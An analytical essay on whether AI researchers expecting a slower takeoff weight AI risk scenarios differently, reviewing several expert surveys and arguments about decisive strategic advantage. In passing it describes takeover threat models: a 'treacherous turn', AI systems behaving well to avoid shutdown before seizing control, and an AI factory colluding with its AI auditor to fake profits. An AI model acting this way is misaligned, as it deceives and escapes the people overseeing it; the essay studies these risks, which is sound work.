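# Do AI researchers who expect a slower takeoff worry about different risks? The survey evidence

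## The question and the data needed to answer it

AI safety is the study of how advanced artificial intelligence could cause large-scale harm, up to human extinction, and how to prevent it. Much of the field's discussion has centred on misalignment, meaning AI systems that pursue goals their developers or users did not intend. The philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky described the original scenarios, which depend heavily on a sudden jump in capability, or "fast takeoff". Kilian, Ventura and Bailey (2022), in *Examining The Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence*, write that fast takeoff "underpins" the standard risk scenario they outlined. Other researchers have since proposed quite different ways AI could cause disaster.

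A common explanation for the field's early focus on misalignment is that its founders assumed a fast takeoff, in which one system quickly gains decisive power. If that is right, researchers who expect a slower takeoff should rank other risks higher.

Surveys can test only the prediction about researchers today. A correlation among people surveyed decades later would be fairly weak evidence about why the founders chose their problems, which is a question of intellectual history. But the explanation would be much less appealing if people who disagree about takeoff worried about the same risks in the same proportions.

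### Takeoff, timelines and the families of risk

Takeoff speed is how quickly AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it, or to transforming the world. It differs from timelines, which are about when human-level AI will arrive. Someone could expect human-level AI in 2030 followed by decades of gradual change, or in 2080 followed by vastly superhuman systems a month later.

AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), a survey of researchers who publish at leading AI venues, had separate questions about timelines and takeoff. On timelines, many respondents estimated when unaided machines would accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues, reports that their combined forecast was a 50% chance by 2047. On takeoff, some respondents assumed that such machines exist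 and estimated the chance that global technological improvement would then speed up dramatically, for example tenfold, within two years and within thirty.

An intelligence explosion is a feedback loop in which AI that does research speeds up further progress in AI. The idea goes back at least to the mathematician I. J. Good, whose 1966 warning about rapid self-improvement appears in *TASRA* (2023), a taxonomy of societal-scale risks from AI. An explosion is one way to get a fast takeoff, and AI Impacts asked separately how likely the loop is to make technological progress more than ten times faster in under five years.

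*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) notes that answers about when human-level AI will arrive shift with how it is defined, and there is no reason to expect answers about takeoff to depend less on wording. Kilian and colleagues, for instance, offered a "competitive" takeoff alongside slow, moderate and fast ones, so their question about speed was also about competition.

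A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough for one actor or system to dominate the world. It links a fast takeoff to the classic misalignment scenario, because rivals have little time to catch up with a system that improves in days.

A risk scenario is a description of how AI could lead to catastrophe, and most of the scenarios in these surveys fall into a few categories. Kilian and colleagues illustrate one category, misalignment, with an AI system that manages the power supply of two towns and takes power from a third to meet its objective, because nobody programmed it not to. The catastrophic scenarios follow the same pattern, with more capable systems and higher stakes.

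Misuse is people deliberately using AI to cause harm, as when a terrorist group uses a model to help design a virus. AI-enabled human takeover is a person or small group using AI to seize or entrench power. An example is a ruling party that no longer needs loyal soldiers because machines do the policing. This could count as misuse, but some surveys give it a separate category.

Structural risk is harm that comes from competition, incentives or institutions rather than from one system's fault or one person's intent. For example, firms might hand over more and more decisions to AI because their competitors already have, until none of them can take the decisions back without falling behind, though all of them would like to. AI Impacts describes the general mechanism as competition that leaves every party worse off, with AI making the competition more intense. *TASRA* has a category for harms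 where no single institution is primarily responsible.

In a multipolar scenario, many AI systems or actors hold power and none dominates. For example, the AI systems of a dozen rival states and companies might run the world economy and bargain with one another over it.

The families overlap. "Multipolar" describes who holds power and "misaligned" describes what is wrong with the systems, so a scenario can be both. *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (Carlier, Clarke and Schuett), which polled safety and governance researchers in August 2020, included one such scenario, in which multiple AIs accidentally learn in training to seek influence and fail catastrophically once they are capable enough. A researcher who stops believing in the lone, fast-moving superintelligence and moves her probability to that scenario has a more multipolar outlook but is still as worried about misalignment.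 Whether she counts for or against the prediction depends on what "other risks" means, and a survey with a single option for misalignment would not record her change of mind.

### The level of risk and the mix of risks

The claim under test is that researchers who expect a slower takeoff divide the risk from AI differently among scenarios. Expecting a slower takeoff could also lower their estimate of the total risk, perhaps because society would have more time to notice and fix problems. People often confuse these two predictions, but either can be true without the other.

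The relation between them is simple. For any scenario, as long as the scenarios do not overlap,

probability of the scenario = probability of an AI catastrophe × share of that probability which belongs to the scenario.

Ana and Ben are hypothetical survey respondents. Ana expects a fast takeoff and puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 40%. Ben expects a slow one and puts the chance at 10%. Both attribute 50% of that risk to misalignment, 30% to structural causes and 20% to misuse.

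| | Total risk | Misalignment | Structural risk | Misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana (fast takeoff) | 40% | 20% | 12% | 8% |
| Ben (slow takeoff) | 10% | 5% | 3% | 2% |

Ben gives every risk, including misalignment, a quarter of the probability that Ana gives it, so he ranks the risks in the same order as she does. Someone who saw only the misalignment column might wrongly conclude that people who expect a slow takeoff have shifted their concern from misalignment to other risks.

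Now suppose Ben keeps his total of 10% but divides it differently, with 20% for misalignment, 50% for structural risk and 30% for misuse. His probabilities become 2%, 5% and 3%. This is the shift that the claim predicts, and structural risk now tops his list. Yet Ana still thinks a structural catastrophe more than twice as likely as he does, at 12% against 5%. A comparison of raw probabilities for structural risk would get the answer backwards. What the test needs is each person's shares, or at least each person's own ranking. (Shares have a quirk of their own: they add up to 100%, so less weight on misalignment means more weight on something else by arithmetic alone. A finding that slow-takeoff people give misalignment less and the rest more is one finding, not two.)

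Some of the older surveys measured how much risk people expected from AI but provide little evidence about which kinds. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*, Müller and Bostrom found in 2012–2014 that people in the philosophy of AI and other speculative fields put the chance of an existential catastrophe at around 20%, compared with around 7% for technical AI researchers. These figures don't show how either group would have divided that risk among different causes. AI Impacts' *AI Risk Surveys* (2023) lists a survey of people working on long-term AI risk, with 44 responses. Its two main questions were how likely the future is to lose much of its value because of too little technical safety research, and how likely it is to do so because AI systems don't do what the people deploying them intended. Neither question compares misalignment with misuse or structural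 risk.

### Why two averages cannot show a link

Suppose a survey of ten people finds that five expect a fast takeoff and five a slow one, and that the average respondent assigns 50% of AI risk to misalignment. At least three patterns of answers would produce these results. The fast-takeoff people might all say 80% and the slow-takeoff people 20%, as the claim predicts. All ten might say 50%, in which case takeoff beliefs make no difference. Or the fast-takeoff people might all say 20% and the slow-takeoff people 80%, the reverse of the prediction.

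Comparing two groups, or one group at two dates, does not help much because groups differ in many ways at once. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), based on interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025, reports that academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at frontier laboratories. If the academics also turned out to worry less about concentrated power, the reason might be their scepticism, or it might be that they do not work at the companies where the power would concentrate.

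Answering this question requires respondent-level data, meaning each person's answers to all the questions, so that an analyst can compare a person's view of takeoff with the same person's scenario weights. (A scenario weight is the share of AI risk, or the degree of concern or resources, that a respondent assigns to one scenario.) According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, most questions in its surveys went to a random subset of between 5% and 50% of respondents, so a survey's total number of respondents is a poor guide to how many answered both a takeoff question and a question about scenarios.

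Timelines cannot stand in for takeoff speed either. In *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk*, a poll from February 2026, respondents who expected human-level AI later leaned towards spending less on the risk of misaligned AI. This does not establish the predicted pattern, because the organisers reported no question on takeoff, and a person with late timelines may well expect a very abrupt takeoff.

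Even good respondent-level data would not show whether expectations about takeoff speed shape worries about risk or the reverse, because either would produce the same correlation. A researcher may decide that takeoff will be slow and begin to worry about institutions as a result. Another may have studied institutions for years and find gradual change more plausible for that reason.

### Probability, concern and resources

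Surveys also differ in how they ask people to assess a scenario. Carlier, Clarke and Schuett asked respondents to assume that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, then estimate the probability that each scenario was the cause. This separates how respondents divide the risk among scenarios from how likely they think a catastrophe is, which makes it the cleanest format for testing whether researchers who expect a slower takeoff worry about different risks. When a reader objected that the answers gave no guidance on what to do, they replied that they had asked about threat models and deliberately left out interventions.

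Concern combines how likely a harm is, how bad it would be and often how near it feels. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, 86% of those who rated the scenarios called the spread of false information, including deepfakes, a substantial or extreme concern over the next thirty years. Respondents could give that rating without believing that deepfakes would end civilisation. Kilian and colleagues had respondents rate likelihood and impact separately. Fast takeoff received the highest impact score of any condition in their study, but a likelihood score below the midpoint. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) also separated the components. It was a Delphi study, in which experts answer in several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing the group's. Noetel's summary of the study (2026) lists probability, severity and overall concern among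 the separate ratings that the experts gave for 24 risks.

Wanting more resources spent on a problem is an even less direct measure of worry about it, because the answer also depends on how much people already spend. The February 2026 poll asked safety leaders whether the community should, "on the current margin", direct more or less towards each kind of risk. Someone can think misalignment is by far the largest risk and still answer "less" because it already gets most of the money. One respondent explained that their answers mainly reflected which issues seemed most neglected. A commenter pointed out that people may have read the question differently, with some imagining a fixed budget and others a growing one in which everything deserves more.

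The claim under test, that the field "put misalignment first", is partly about priorities. An answer about where extra money should go reflects the gap between where a person thinks the money goes now and where they want it to go. Two people with opposite views of takeoff could both ask for more work on structural risk if both thought the field had neglected it.

### The surveys compared

The table covers the surveys and interviews that come closest to addressing the question. AI Impacts has run its survey four times, with 352 respondents in 2016, 738 in 2022, 2,778 in 2023 and 1,580 in the 2024 edition (AI Impacts, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*). The table includes the 2023 edition, which is the largest.

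Only Kilian and colleagues and AI Impacts collected numerical answers about both takeoff and risk scenarios in the same survey. Kilian and colleagues published correlations among their ratings. AI Impacts summarised its results question by question, but the anonymised answers are available to anyone who wants to check whether views on takeoff and risk are linked.

| Survey | Date | Population | Respondents | Takeoff asked? | Scenario weights asked? | Link reported? |
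|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* | August 2020 | AI safety and governance researchers | 75 of 135 invited | Not in the published results | Yes: probability, given a catastrophe | No |
| Kilian and colleagues | Paper of 2022 | AI researchers, risk analysts, members of AI alignment forums | 79 on likelihood, 42 on impact | Yes: slow, moderate, competitive, fast | Yes: likelihood and impact of misuse, failure and structural risk | Correlations among ratings |
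| AI Impacts | October 2023 | Authors at six leading AI venues | 2,778 | Yes: 282 to 299 answers per question | Concern about 11 scenarios: 1,345 answers | Not in the summary; anonymised answers public |
| *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* | August–September 2025 | Researchers at frontier laboratories and universities | 25 | Yes, in interviews about intelligence explosions | Concerns in conversation, no weights | Only a split between laboratories and academia over explosive growth |
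| Saeri and colleagues | Late 2025 | International AI experts | 272 | Not among the listed ratings | Yes: probability, severity and concern for 24 risks | No |
| *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk* | February 2026 | Attendees of a summit on existential risk | 59 | None reported; timelines only | Marginal resources | With timelines only |

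## Why takeoff speed might change which risks matter most

The argument that takeoff speed affects the kinds of risk we face begins with a scenario in which one AI project, in a world otherwise much like today's, goes through a takeoff lasting days or weeks, perhaps because of an intelligence explosion. The project's system, or whoever controls it, gains a decisive strategic advantage before any rival can catch up. If the system's goals are wrong, people find out too late, because weaker versions did not exist long enough to misbehave in public. By the time the strong version misbehaves, people can no longer switch it off, so its goals determine the outcome.

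Other risks have little chance to arise in a fast takeoff. Firms would not have a decade to become gradually dependent on AI, and terrorists could not misuse a system they never had access to.

If the same rise in AI capability took ten or twenty years, a dozen firms and several governments would have systems of similar ability at any given moment. Early systems would fail publicly, engineers would learn from the failures, and legislatures would have time to react. This process might well catch misalignment, since no company wants a product that disobeys it. Trial and error would do much less to reduce the risks from competition between companies, war between states, or criminals with capable systems of their own, so these would make up more of the remaining risk.

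One claim is that a slow takeoff lowers the risk from misalignment, and another is that it raises the other risks. If either were true, misalignment would make up a smaller share of the total risk.

In *A shift in arguments for AI risk*, Adamczewski traces three claims in Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* to the assumption of a discontinuous jump in capability: that a single system could gain a decisive strategic advantage, that developers cannot solve alignment by trial and error, and that a "treacherous turn" is likely, in which a misaligned system behaves well until it is strong enough to stop pretending. All three are weaker without the jump. A commenter on his essay points out that less capable systems would presumably try to deceive people and fail, and someone would notice. *Continuity Assumptions*, an essay in favour of gradual progress, finds that thirteen numbered points in a single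 post by Yudkowsky about the dangers of AI depend heavily on a discontinuity, but it also warns that gradual progress is not necessarily safe.

The argument depends on a gap between projects, and speed matters because it might produce one. *Comparison of AI takeoff scenarios*, a page on Issa Rice's wiki, shows that views on speed and on such a gap can vary independently. Yudkowsky's fast takeoff has an intelligence explosion, a discontinuity and a decisive advantage. Alignment researcher Paul Christiano's slow takeoff has only the intelligence explosion. Forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo expects a decisive advantage without a discontinuity. A survey question about speed alone would not fully distinguish these views.

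### The move away from arguments that need a jump

Around 2018 and 2019, several researchers noticed that the reasons people gave for working on AI safety had changed. In *How sure are we about this AI stuff?*, a talk at an effective altruism conference, Garfinkel (2018) described a standard disaster scenario in which a single system makes a massive jump and then pursues a crude goal on its own. He doubted that anyone should expect such jumps. He treated instability (such as great-power war) and lock-in (early decisions about AI with very lasting effects) as separate reasons to work on AI, though he had reservations about both.

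In *Disentangling arguments for the importance of AI safety*, Ngo (2019) identified at least six such arguments after attending a conference. A person could believe any one of them without the others. In the comments, he said he thought a greater percentage of safety researchers expected a slow takeoff than before, and that there was less focus on self-improving AI, but he added that he was a newcomer and might be wrong.

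Among the later arguments Adamczewski discussed, those of Christiano and Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, kept the concern about misalignment without assuming a jump. Other people focused on misuse, great-power war and the erosion of human values through competition, none of which crucially depends on a jump. But Adamczewski thought that these risks were rarely existential in scale. If he is right, a researcher could become much more worried about war and still attribute nearly all *existential* risk to misalignment. A survey that asks only about existential catastrophes would barely detect this change.

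All this loosely fits the prediction, since slow takeoff and the newer arguments gained ground in the same years. But these are accounts of a field, and a field can change without anyone in it changing their mind. One of Ngo's explanations was that newcomers had brought new perspectives. A reader of Adamczewski suggested that plenty of people in 2010 thought the main danger was bad people using AI, and that the community had since expanded to include them.

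The usual explanation also oversimplifies the history of the early arguments. A participant in the early discussions told Ngo that a fast intelligence explosion was only part of the reason for the focus on creating a singleton (a single power in control of the world). He said some participants also thought that a competitive multipolar world might end badly whatever anyone did. So at least some early thinkers who expected a fast takeoff already had structural worries too.

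Garfinkel suggested that if a community's interest in AI stays constant while its reasons for that interest change, motivated reasoning may be at work. He called this "justification drift". In that case, people who changed their beliefs about takeoff would find new reasons for what they were already doing, and their priorities might not change much.

### What a slow takeoff leaves for safety researchers to do

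In *Takeoff speeds have a huge effect on what it means to work*, Shlegeris (2022) describes how a researcher's beliefs about takeoff speed change their job. In a fast takeoff, he writes, the danger never looks much more obvious than it does now, so people already motivated by existential risk will do most of the alignment research. In a slow takeoff, many alignment problems show up early in systems too weak to be catastrophic, and industry works hard on them for commercial reasons. In that case, he argues, safety researchers should try to predict which problems industry will neglect and work on those.

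His example is a group of techniques for supervising AI, such as having systems debate each other or help people evaluate newer systems. He had thought that only people worried about alignment would come up with these ideas. Once he took slow takeoff seriously, it seemed to him that any developer would try simple versions of them, and that the researchers who proposed them had contributed by working out how far such methods could go. Research in a fast-takeoff world means answering technical questions, but in a slow-takeoff world researchers choosing a project also have to guess what will be obvious to whom, and when.

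This supports only part of the prediction. Shlegeris expects less of the alignment problem to be left over in a slow takeoff, but he proposes more alignment research to deal with the remainder. He fears that the developers in charge will lack caution or fail to plan ahead. That is partly a worry about institutions, but the resulting catastrophe would still be misalignment.

He also says that even after he had mostly accepted slow takeoff, he kept "implicitly assuming fast takeoffs" when he pictured how advanced AI would arrive. A survey respondent in that position would choose "slow" on a takeoff question and then answer the scenario questions with a fast takeoff in mind.

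### A slow takeoff can still produce one winner

The prediction also assumes that slow takeoffs leave power spread among many actors. Kokotajlo (2019) disputed this in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*. For the sake of argument, he accepted Christiano's forecast that the future will be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster, and still put the chance that one project or AI could gain a decisive advantage at 30% or more.

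He claimed that several times in the last 300 years, the most powerful state could have conquered the whole world as it had been 30 years before. His example was Germany in 1939 conquering the world of 1910. So during industrialisation, a lead of about 30 years would have been enough to dominate everyone else. If progress runs 10 to 100 times faster, the necessary lead shrinks to between 0.3 and 3 years, and technology projects quite often have leads of that size.

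He thought a project could stay ahead by using everyone's public discoveries while keeping its own secret. Spying and leaks would not become ten times faster just because research had, since the people and institutions would be much the same. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still took four more years to build a bomb.

In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* he withdrew the claim that such a lead would probably last. He had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. Roughly,

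lead in years = ideas by which the leader is ahead ÷ ideas the follower gains per year.

Suppose the leader is 300 ideas ahead and the follower acquires 100 ideas a year, so the lead is three years. If progress speeds up tenfold and the gap stays at 300 ideas, the lead falls to 0.3 years. According to the argument from military history, a project at that speed needs a lead of about three years to dominate, so it would have to be 3,000 ideas ahead.

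Whether the gap can grow like that depends on where the ideas come from. If each project makes all its own discoveries, the gap in ideas widens as both accelerate, but the lead in time stays the same. Kokotajlo compares the projects to two identical cars accelerating on a motorway slip road. A car that enters three seconds ahead is still three seconds ahead at the end, though the distance between them has grown. But if 90% of the leader's new ideas come from public discoveries, most of the acceleration speeds up both projects equally, and the lead in time shrinks sharply. Keeping a three-year lead through a soft takeoff would then be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a 30-year lead during the twentieth century.

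People have two conflicting intuitions about how large a lead an actor would need to take over the world. The economic intuition is that everyone else would oppose the actor, who would therefore need a large fraction of the world's output, computing power or military strength. On this view, a slow takeoff with many competitors is fairly unlikely to produce a single winner. The historical intuition is that people have repeatedly gained enormous power starting from almost nothing. Hitler controlled a negligible part of the world's resources in 1920 and much of Europe twenty years later. If persuasion and political skill can do that for a human, an AI system might not need to outproduce anyone. Kokotajlo similarly imagines a company gaining control of the United States government through lobbying and activism, without a war.

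His correction supports the ordinary view more than his original essay did. The more widely a takeoff spreads progress, the harder it is for one project to stay ahead. But he still thought a slow takeoff could produce a single winner, because a company with 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably have enough for a decisive advantage.

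The review also contains a small piece of evidence about how people's worries change. Kokotajlo wrote that his thinking had shifted away from decisive advantages, and that a version of one of Christiano's scenarios, in which many AI systems turn on humans together, now seemed to him the most plausible route to doom. He still worried about misalignment, but in several systems instead of one.

### How speed bears on the number of dominant systems

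How takeoff speed affects the number of dominant AI systems depends on what else speeds up. If AI research ran a hundred times faster than today while publication, hiring and espionage continued at today's pace, a one-year lead would be equivalent to a hundred-year lead today, and one project would probably win. If every part of society ran a hundred times faster, a one-year lead would be just as large, but it would be as hard to obtain as a hundred-year lead is now, so speed would not affect the number of winners.

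The truth is presumably somewhere between the two. A faster takeoff should speed up AI research more than it speeds up the sharing of results, because sharing depends on people and institutions that change slowly. So faster takeoffs should produce fewer dominant systems, though it's hard to say how strong the effect is.

A fast takeoff can still have a multipolar outcome. The AI researcher Andrew Critch has described a "flash economy" in which several systems become superintelligent over a few months, after their developers share a breakthrough, and then divide up the Earth among themselves. Conversely, an intelligence explosion that arrives after years of gradual change could still turn a small research advantage into a large one. Perhaps only people who expect no explosion at all should confidently expect a multipolar world. A survey that puts them in the same "slow" group as people who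 expect a delayed explosion would mix two quite different outlooks.

### Misalignment without a jump

Christiano's essay "What failure looks like" describes two gradual catastrophes. In the first, companies and governments give AI systems goals that are easy to measure, such as fewer reported crimes or more wealth on paper. The systems get better at pursuing these measures and take over more decisions. Every official indicator looks good while people gradually lose control of the future, with no particular moment when it becomes too late. In the second, systems pick up a desire for influence during training and behave well because misbehaving would get them shut down. Then a war or a natural disaster sets off a cascade of failures, and the systems use the confusion to take control.

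Both slow versions of misalignment need an explanation for why nobody stops the danger, whereas in a fast takeoff the speed itself explains it. If the danger builds up over years, the scenario requires people to keep deploying systems despite it. The usual explanation is competition between firms or armies, which is also the mechanism in structural risk. The slow versions of misalignment are therefore partly structural, and a respondent could reasonably file them under either heading.

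People also disagree about how much the extra time would help. States have avoided using nuclear weapons in war since 1945, which suggests that people can restrain a technology when its dangers are plain. Climate change is a less encouraging example. Scientists calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and broadly agreed about the problem by the 1980s, but emissions kept rising because the benefits were immediate and the harm was spread across everyone.

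People might not learn the right lesson from visible failures either. Suppose an AI-run factory colludes with its AI auditor to report nonexistent profits. Better monitoring might end the fraud, or the next generation of systems might learn to hide it better. A reader of Adamczewski imagined decades of worsening accidents in which the response becomes bitterly political, with some countries banning the research and others speeding it up. He was fairly confident that a takeoff lasting 200 years would be slow enough to be safe, but much less confident about anything faster.

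### Fast takeoff and human power

The prediction is weakest for AI-enabled human takeover. Forethought, a research organisation, argued in 2025 that a fast takeoff can raise the risk that a small group seizes power. The lead that makes a misaligned system dangerous is just as useful to people who control an obedient one. Seizing a country normally takes the cooperation of thousands of people, some of whom will refuse, but a group with capable, obedient AI needs far fewer. If takeoff is fast, the courts, the army and the press may not find out what the group has until it is too late to do much about it.

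A slow takeoff helps would-be rulers in other ways. A government could automate its police and bureaucracy over twenty years without doing anything dramatic enough to provoke a revolt. More groups would also have capable AI, but each would face more rivals, and it isn't obvious which effect is larger.

Even if a faster takeoff makes human takeover more likely, human takeover could still make up a smaller share of the total risk. Suppose that in a fast takeoff misalignment has a 24% chance of causing a catastrophe and human takeover a 6% chance, and that in a slow one the figures are 6% and 4%. Human takeover is then more likely in the fast takeoff, but it makes up only 20% of the combined risk there, compared with 40% in the slow one. So a researcher could accept everything Forethought says and still give human takeover more relative weight if she expects a slow takeoff.

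For similar reasons, it is unclear how takeoff speed affects the risk of misuse by terrorists or criminals. In a slow takeoff, many more people get access to dangerous capabilities before anyone has overwhelming power, but defenders also have time to improve cybersecurity or prepare for new diseases. A fast takeoff could keep the best systems inside one laboratory or, if somebody leaks them, let attackers use them before defenders are ready.

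The prediction seems safest for structural risk, because competition requires more than one competitor. But expecting a *fast* takeoff could also make someone worry more about races and war. A reader of Adamczewski pointed out that arms races depend on people expecting a sudden gain in capability to give them a first-mover advantage. States that expect slow progress have less reason to cut corners, because coming second by a few months would not be fatal.

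### Less worried overall

Expecting a slow takeoff might also just make people less worried. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* argues that a gradual takeoff is safer than an abrupt one, partly because time during takeoff is more valuable than time before it. *The Polarity Problem*, a draft paper, suggests that a future with several superintelligences would probably be safer than a future with one, because humans would be less likely to lose power. This conflicts with the view that a multipolar world is an additional source of danger.

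If a slow takeoff lowered every risk by the same proportion, each risk's share of the total would stay the same, as it did for the hypothetical Ana and Ben. But the usual reasons for optimism are mostly about misalignment. Early failures and extra years of alignment research do little to prevent a war. So a researcher who became less worried for these reasons would give misalignment a smaller share and everything else a larger one, without thinking any other catastrophe more likely than before. This is probably the most plausible form of the prediction, and it is much weaker than the claim that slow-takeoff researchers fear new things.

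Researchers who expect a slower takeoff might still prioritize misalignment. A post from the Global Priorities Project recommends that safety researchers generally focus on fast takeoff scenarios today, because much less safety work would be done in total if takeoff were fast, and each extra piece of work would make a larger difference. A participant in *Commentary on AGI Safety from First Principles*, a discussion of an essay series by Ngo, gives another reason. Altering the first AI's goals would be hugely influential in a fast transition to a singleton, but the outcome is much harder to change in a predictable way if many generations of AI gradually come to run the economy. Someone who thinks a fast takeoff has only a 20% chance could therefore spend her whole career preparing for one, and her answers to a survey about resources would look like those of a conventional misalignment researcher.

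The table shows whether each argument would raise or lower a family's share of AI risk if a researcher expected a slow takeoff instead of a fast one. A dash means the argument has no clear implication for that family.

| Argument | One misaligned system | Many misaligned systems | Structural risk, including war | Misuse | AI-enabled human takeover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only a fast takeoff leaves no time to correct a lone, dominant system | Down | Up | Up | Up | — |
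| One project can win even in a slow takeoff | Little change | Little change | Little change | Little change | Little change |
| Misalignment can build up gradually across many systems | Down | Up | Up if the survey counts the competition behind it | — | — |
| Expecting a sudden lead makes states and firms race | — | — | Down | — | — |
| A slow takeoff gives more people access to dangerous AI | — | — | — | Up | — |
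| A slow takeoff gives defenders time to prepare | — | — | — | Down | — |
| A fast takeoff helps a small group seize power | — | — | — | — | Unclear: less probable, but the share could rise |
| Early failures and extra safety work mainly reduce misalignment | Down | Down | Up | Up | Up |
| A slow takeoff reduces every risk in proportion | No change | No change | No change | No change | No change |

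## The 2020 survey of 75 AI safety and governance researchers

In August 2020, Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett asked people who worked on AI safety and governance to suppose that AI caused an existential catastrophe and to say how. They invited 135 people, and 75 (56%) replied. The 135 included independent researchers and people at about a dozen organisations, among them Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky works, and the grant-maker Open Philanthropy.

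The survey summary, published in June 2021, reports no question about takeoff speed, so it can't test the prediction directly. It does contain the cleanest data anyone has collected on how this group weighs different scenarios, and one result about how people's views had changed.

### The five scenarios

*Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* took its five scenarios from well-known writings about AI risk and added an "other" option. Two of the scenarios, one about influence-seeking and one about easy-to-measure goals, are the gradual catastrophes from Christiano's "What failure looks like".

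| Scenario | What happens | AI systems involved | Does the description mention speed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Superintelligence" | A system with goals hostile to humanity becomes able to dominate the world, and the future contains very little of what we value | One | Yes: "quickly" |
| Influence-seeking | AIs accidentally learn in training to seek influence, then fail catastrophically once they are capable enough | Several | No |
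| Easy-to-measure goals | AIs pursue goals that are easy to measure instead of what people care about, and humans permanently lose some influence over the future | Several | No |
| War | Developments in AI worsen a war between humans, who cause the catastrophe by their own deliberate actions | Not specified | No |
| Misuse | One or more actors deliberately use AI to cause the catastrophe, outside such a war | Not specified | No |

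The survey had no separate category for AI-enabled human takeover, which respondents presumably had to put under misuse or "other". It had none for structural risk either, so someone worried about competition between firms could have chosen war, easy-to-measure goals or "other", depending on how she thought the competition would end.

The definition of an AI catastrophe was also very broad, covering any existential catastrophe that humanity could have avoided by developing, deploying or governing AI differently. A commenter pointed out that this technically includes a nuclear war in 2050 that a well-behaved AI would have prevented had it been built in time. The authors replied that they had meant to include such cases and should have said so clearly in the instructions. They guessed that most respondents hadn't thought of them.

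### A near-even split that hides disagreement

The median respondent gave each of the five scenarios between 10% and 12.5% of the risk, and gave 20% to "other". The means were higher, at 15% to 18% for the five scenarios and 25% for "other", because a few people gave very high numbers. (If nine people say 10% and one says 70%, the median is 10% but the mean is 16%.)

Hardly any respondents thought all the scenarios about equally likely. The averages were similar because respondents differed over which scenarios were most likely. Dividing the risk evenly among six options would give each about 17%, but 96% of respondents gave at least one scenario 10% or less, 89% did so for at least two, and 64% for at least three. About half gave two or more scenarios no more than 5%. Every scenario had at least one respondent who gave it 70% or more.

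The authors measured this disagreement with the mean absolute deviation, which is how far the typical answer lies from the average answer. For comparison, they imagined six equal camps, each putting 100% on a different option. The average for any scenario would then be one sixth. One sixth of the people would be five sixths away from that average, and the other five sixths of the people would be one sixth away, so

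mean absolute deviation = (1/6 × 5/6) + (5/6 × 1/6) ≈ 28 percentage points.

The actual figures ranged from 9 to 18 points. The figure for "Superintelligence" was 13, about half of what complete polarisation would produce. A quarter of respondents gave that scenario 5% or less, and another quarter gave it 20% or more.

The researchers disagreed a lot but didn't fall into distinct groups. Their disagreement is useful for testing the prediction, because if everyone had given the same weights, there would be no differences for takeoff beliefs to explain. But respondents were unsure of their answers. Their median confidence was 2 on a scale from 0 ("completely uncertain, I selected my answers randomly") to 6 (as certain as about a fair die). Some of the disagreement is probably noise, and the same person might have given rather different numbers a month later.

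The median respondent gave the three misalignment scenarios a total of 50%. The true figure for misalignment is probably somewhat higher, since at least a few of the "other" scenarios respondents described were explicitly variations on those three.

Within that half, the scenario with a single superintelligence got about as much weight as each of the others. The mean shares were 16% for "Superintelligence", 16% for influence-seeking and 18% for easy-to-measure goals. So about two thirds of the weight on misalignment went to scenarios that involve several systems and were not described as requiring speed. If these researchers had once thought mainly about a single, fast-moving system, they had since spread their concern over more kinds of misalignment and moved some of it to war and misuse.

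### Why 69% had lowered their estimate for "Superintelligence"

On the survey question that comes closest to testing the prediction, 69% of respondents reported that they had lowered their probability for the "Superintelligence" scenario since their first year in AI safety or governance. That is about 52 people if all 75 answered.

The survey is better evidence than the essays from 2018 and 2019, which described a change in the field without showing that anyone in it had changed their mind. Most respondents said they had changed theirs, though their answers relied on memory.

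But the answers don't show why. *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* warns that respondents may just have decided that some other catastrophe was more likely to happen first, without coming to doubt fast takeoff or any other premise of the scenario.

Researchers also had more scenarios to choose from by 2020. Nearly all the scenarios other than the lone superintelligence had become prominent only in the previous four years or so, according to the survey report. Imagine a researcher who joined the field in 2014, when the lone superintelligence was almost the only scenario described in detail, and assigned it 70% of the risk. By 2020 she has read about influence-seeking systems, easy-to-measure goals and wars over AI, and she assigns it 20%, though her view of takeoff speed may not have changed.

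The decline may also reflect how researchers entered the field. Some presumably joined because Bostrom's book convinced them of its most famous scenario. People who start with an unusually high estimate have more room to lower it than to raise it, so I expect this alone would produce some decline.

The 69% figure also counts every decline equally, whether from 15% to 10% or from 80% to 5%. The summary doesn't specify whether the estimates were shares of AI risk or absolute probabilities. A researcher who halved her probability for every AI catastrophe would have lowered her absolute probability for "Superintelligence" without changing its share of the total risk. There is no published equivalent of the 69% figure for the other scenarios. If most people had also lowered their estimates for misuse, growing optimism would be the natural explanation.

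### The scenario has speed built into it

The survey describes "Superintelligence" as a scenario in which a single system with hostile goals "quickly" becomes capable of dominating the world. Anyone who thinks AI will improve slowly has to give this a low probability, whatever else they believe. So if the survey had asked about takeoff and found that people who expected a slow one gave less weight to "Superintelligence", that result would have been much less informative than it sounds.

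Given that a catastrophe happens,

probability of "Superintelligence" = probability of a fast takeoff × probability that one system dominates, if takeoff is fast × probability that its goals are hostile, if both of those hold.

Someone who puts these at 60%, 50% and 80% gives the scenario a 24% chance. If she lowers only the chance of a fast takeoff, to 20%, the scenario falls to 8%, even though she has learned nothing about hostile goals or wars. A correlation between takeoff beliefs and this scenario would therefore follow partly from how the scenario is defined.

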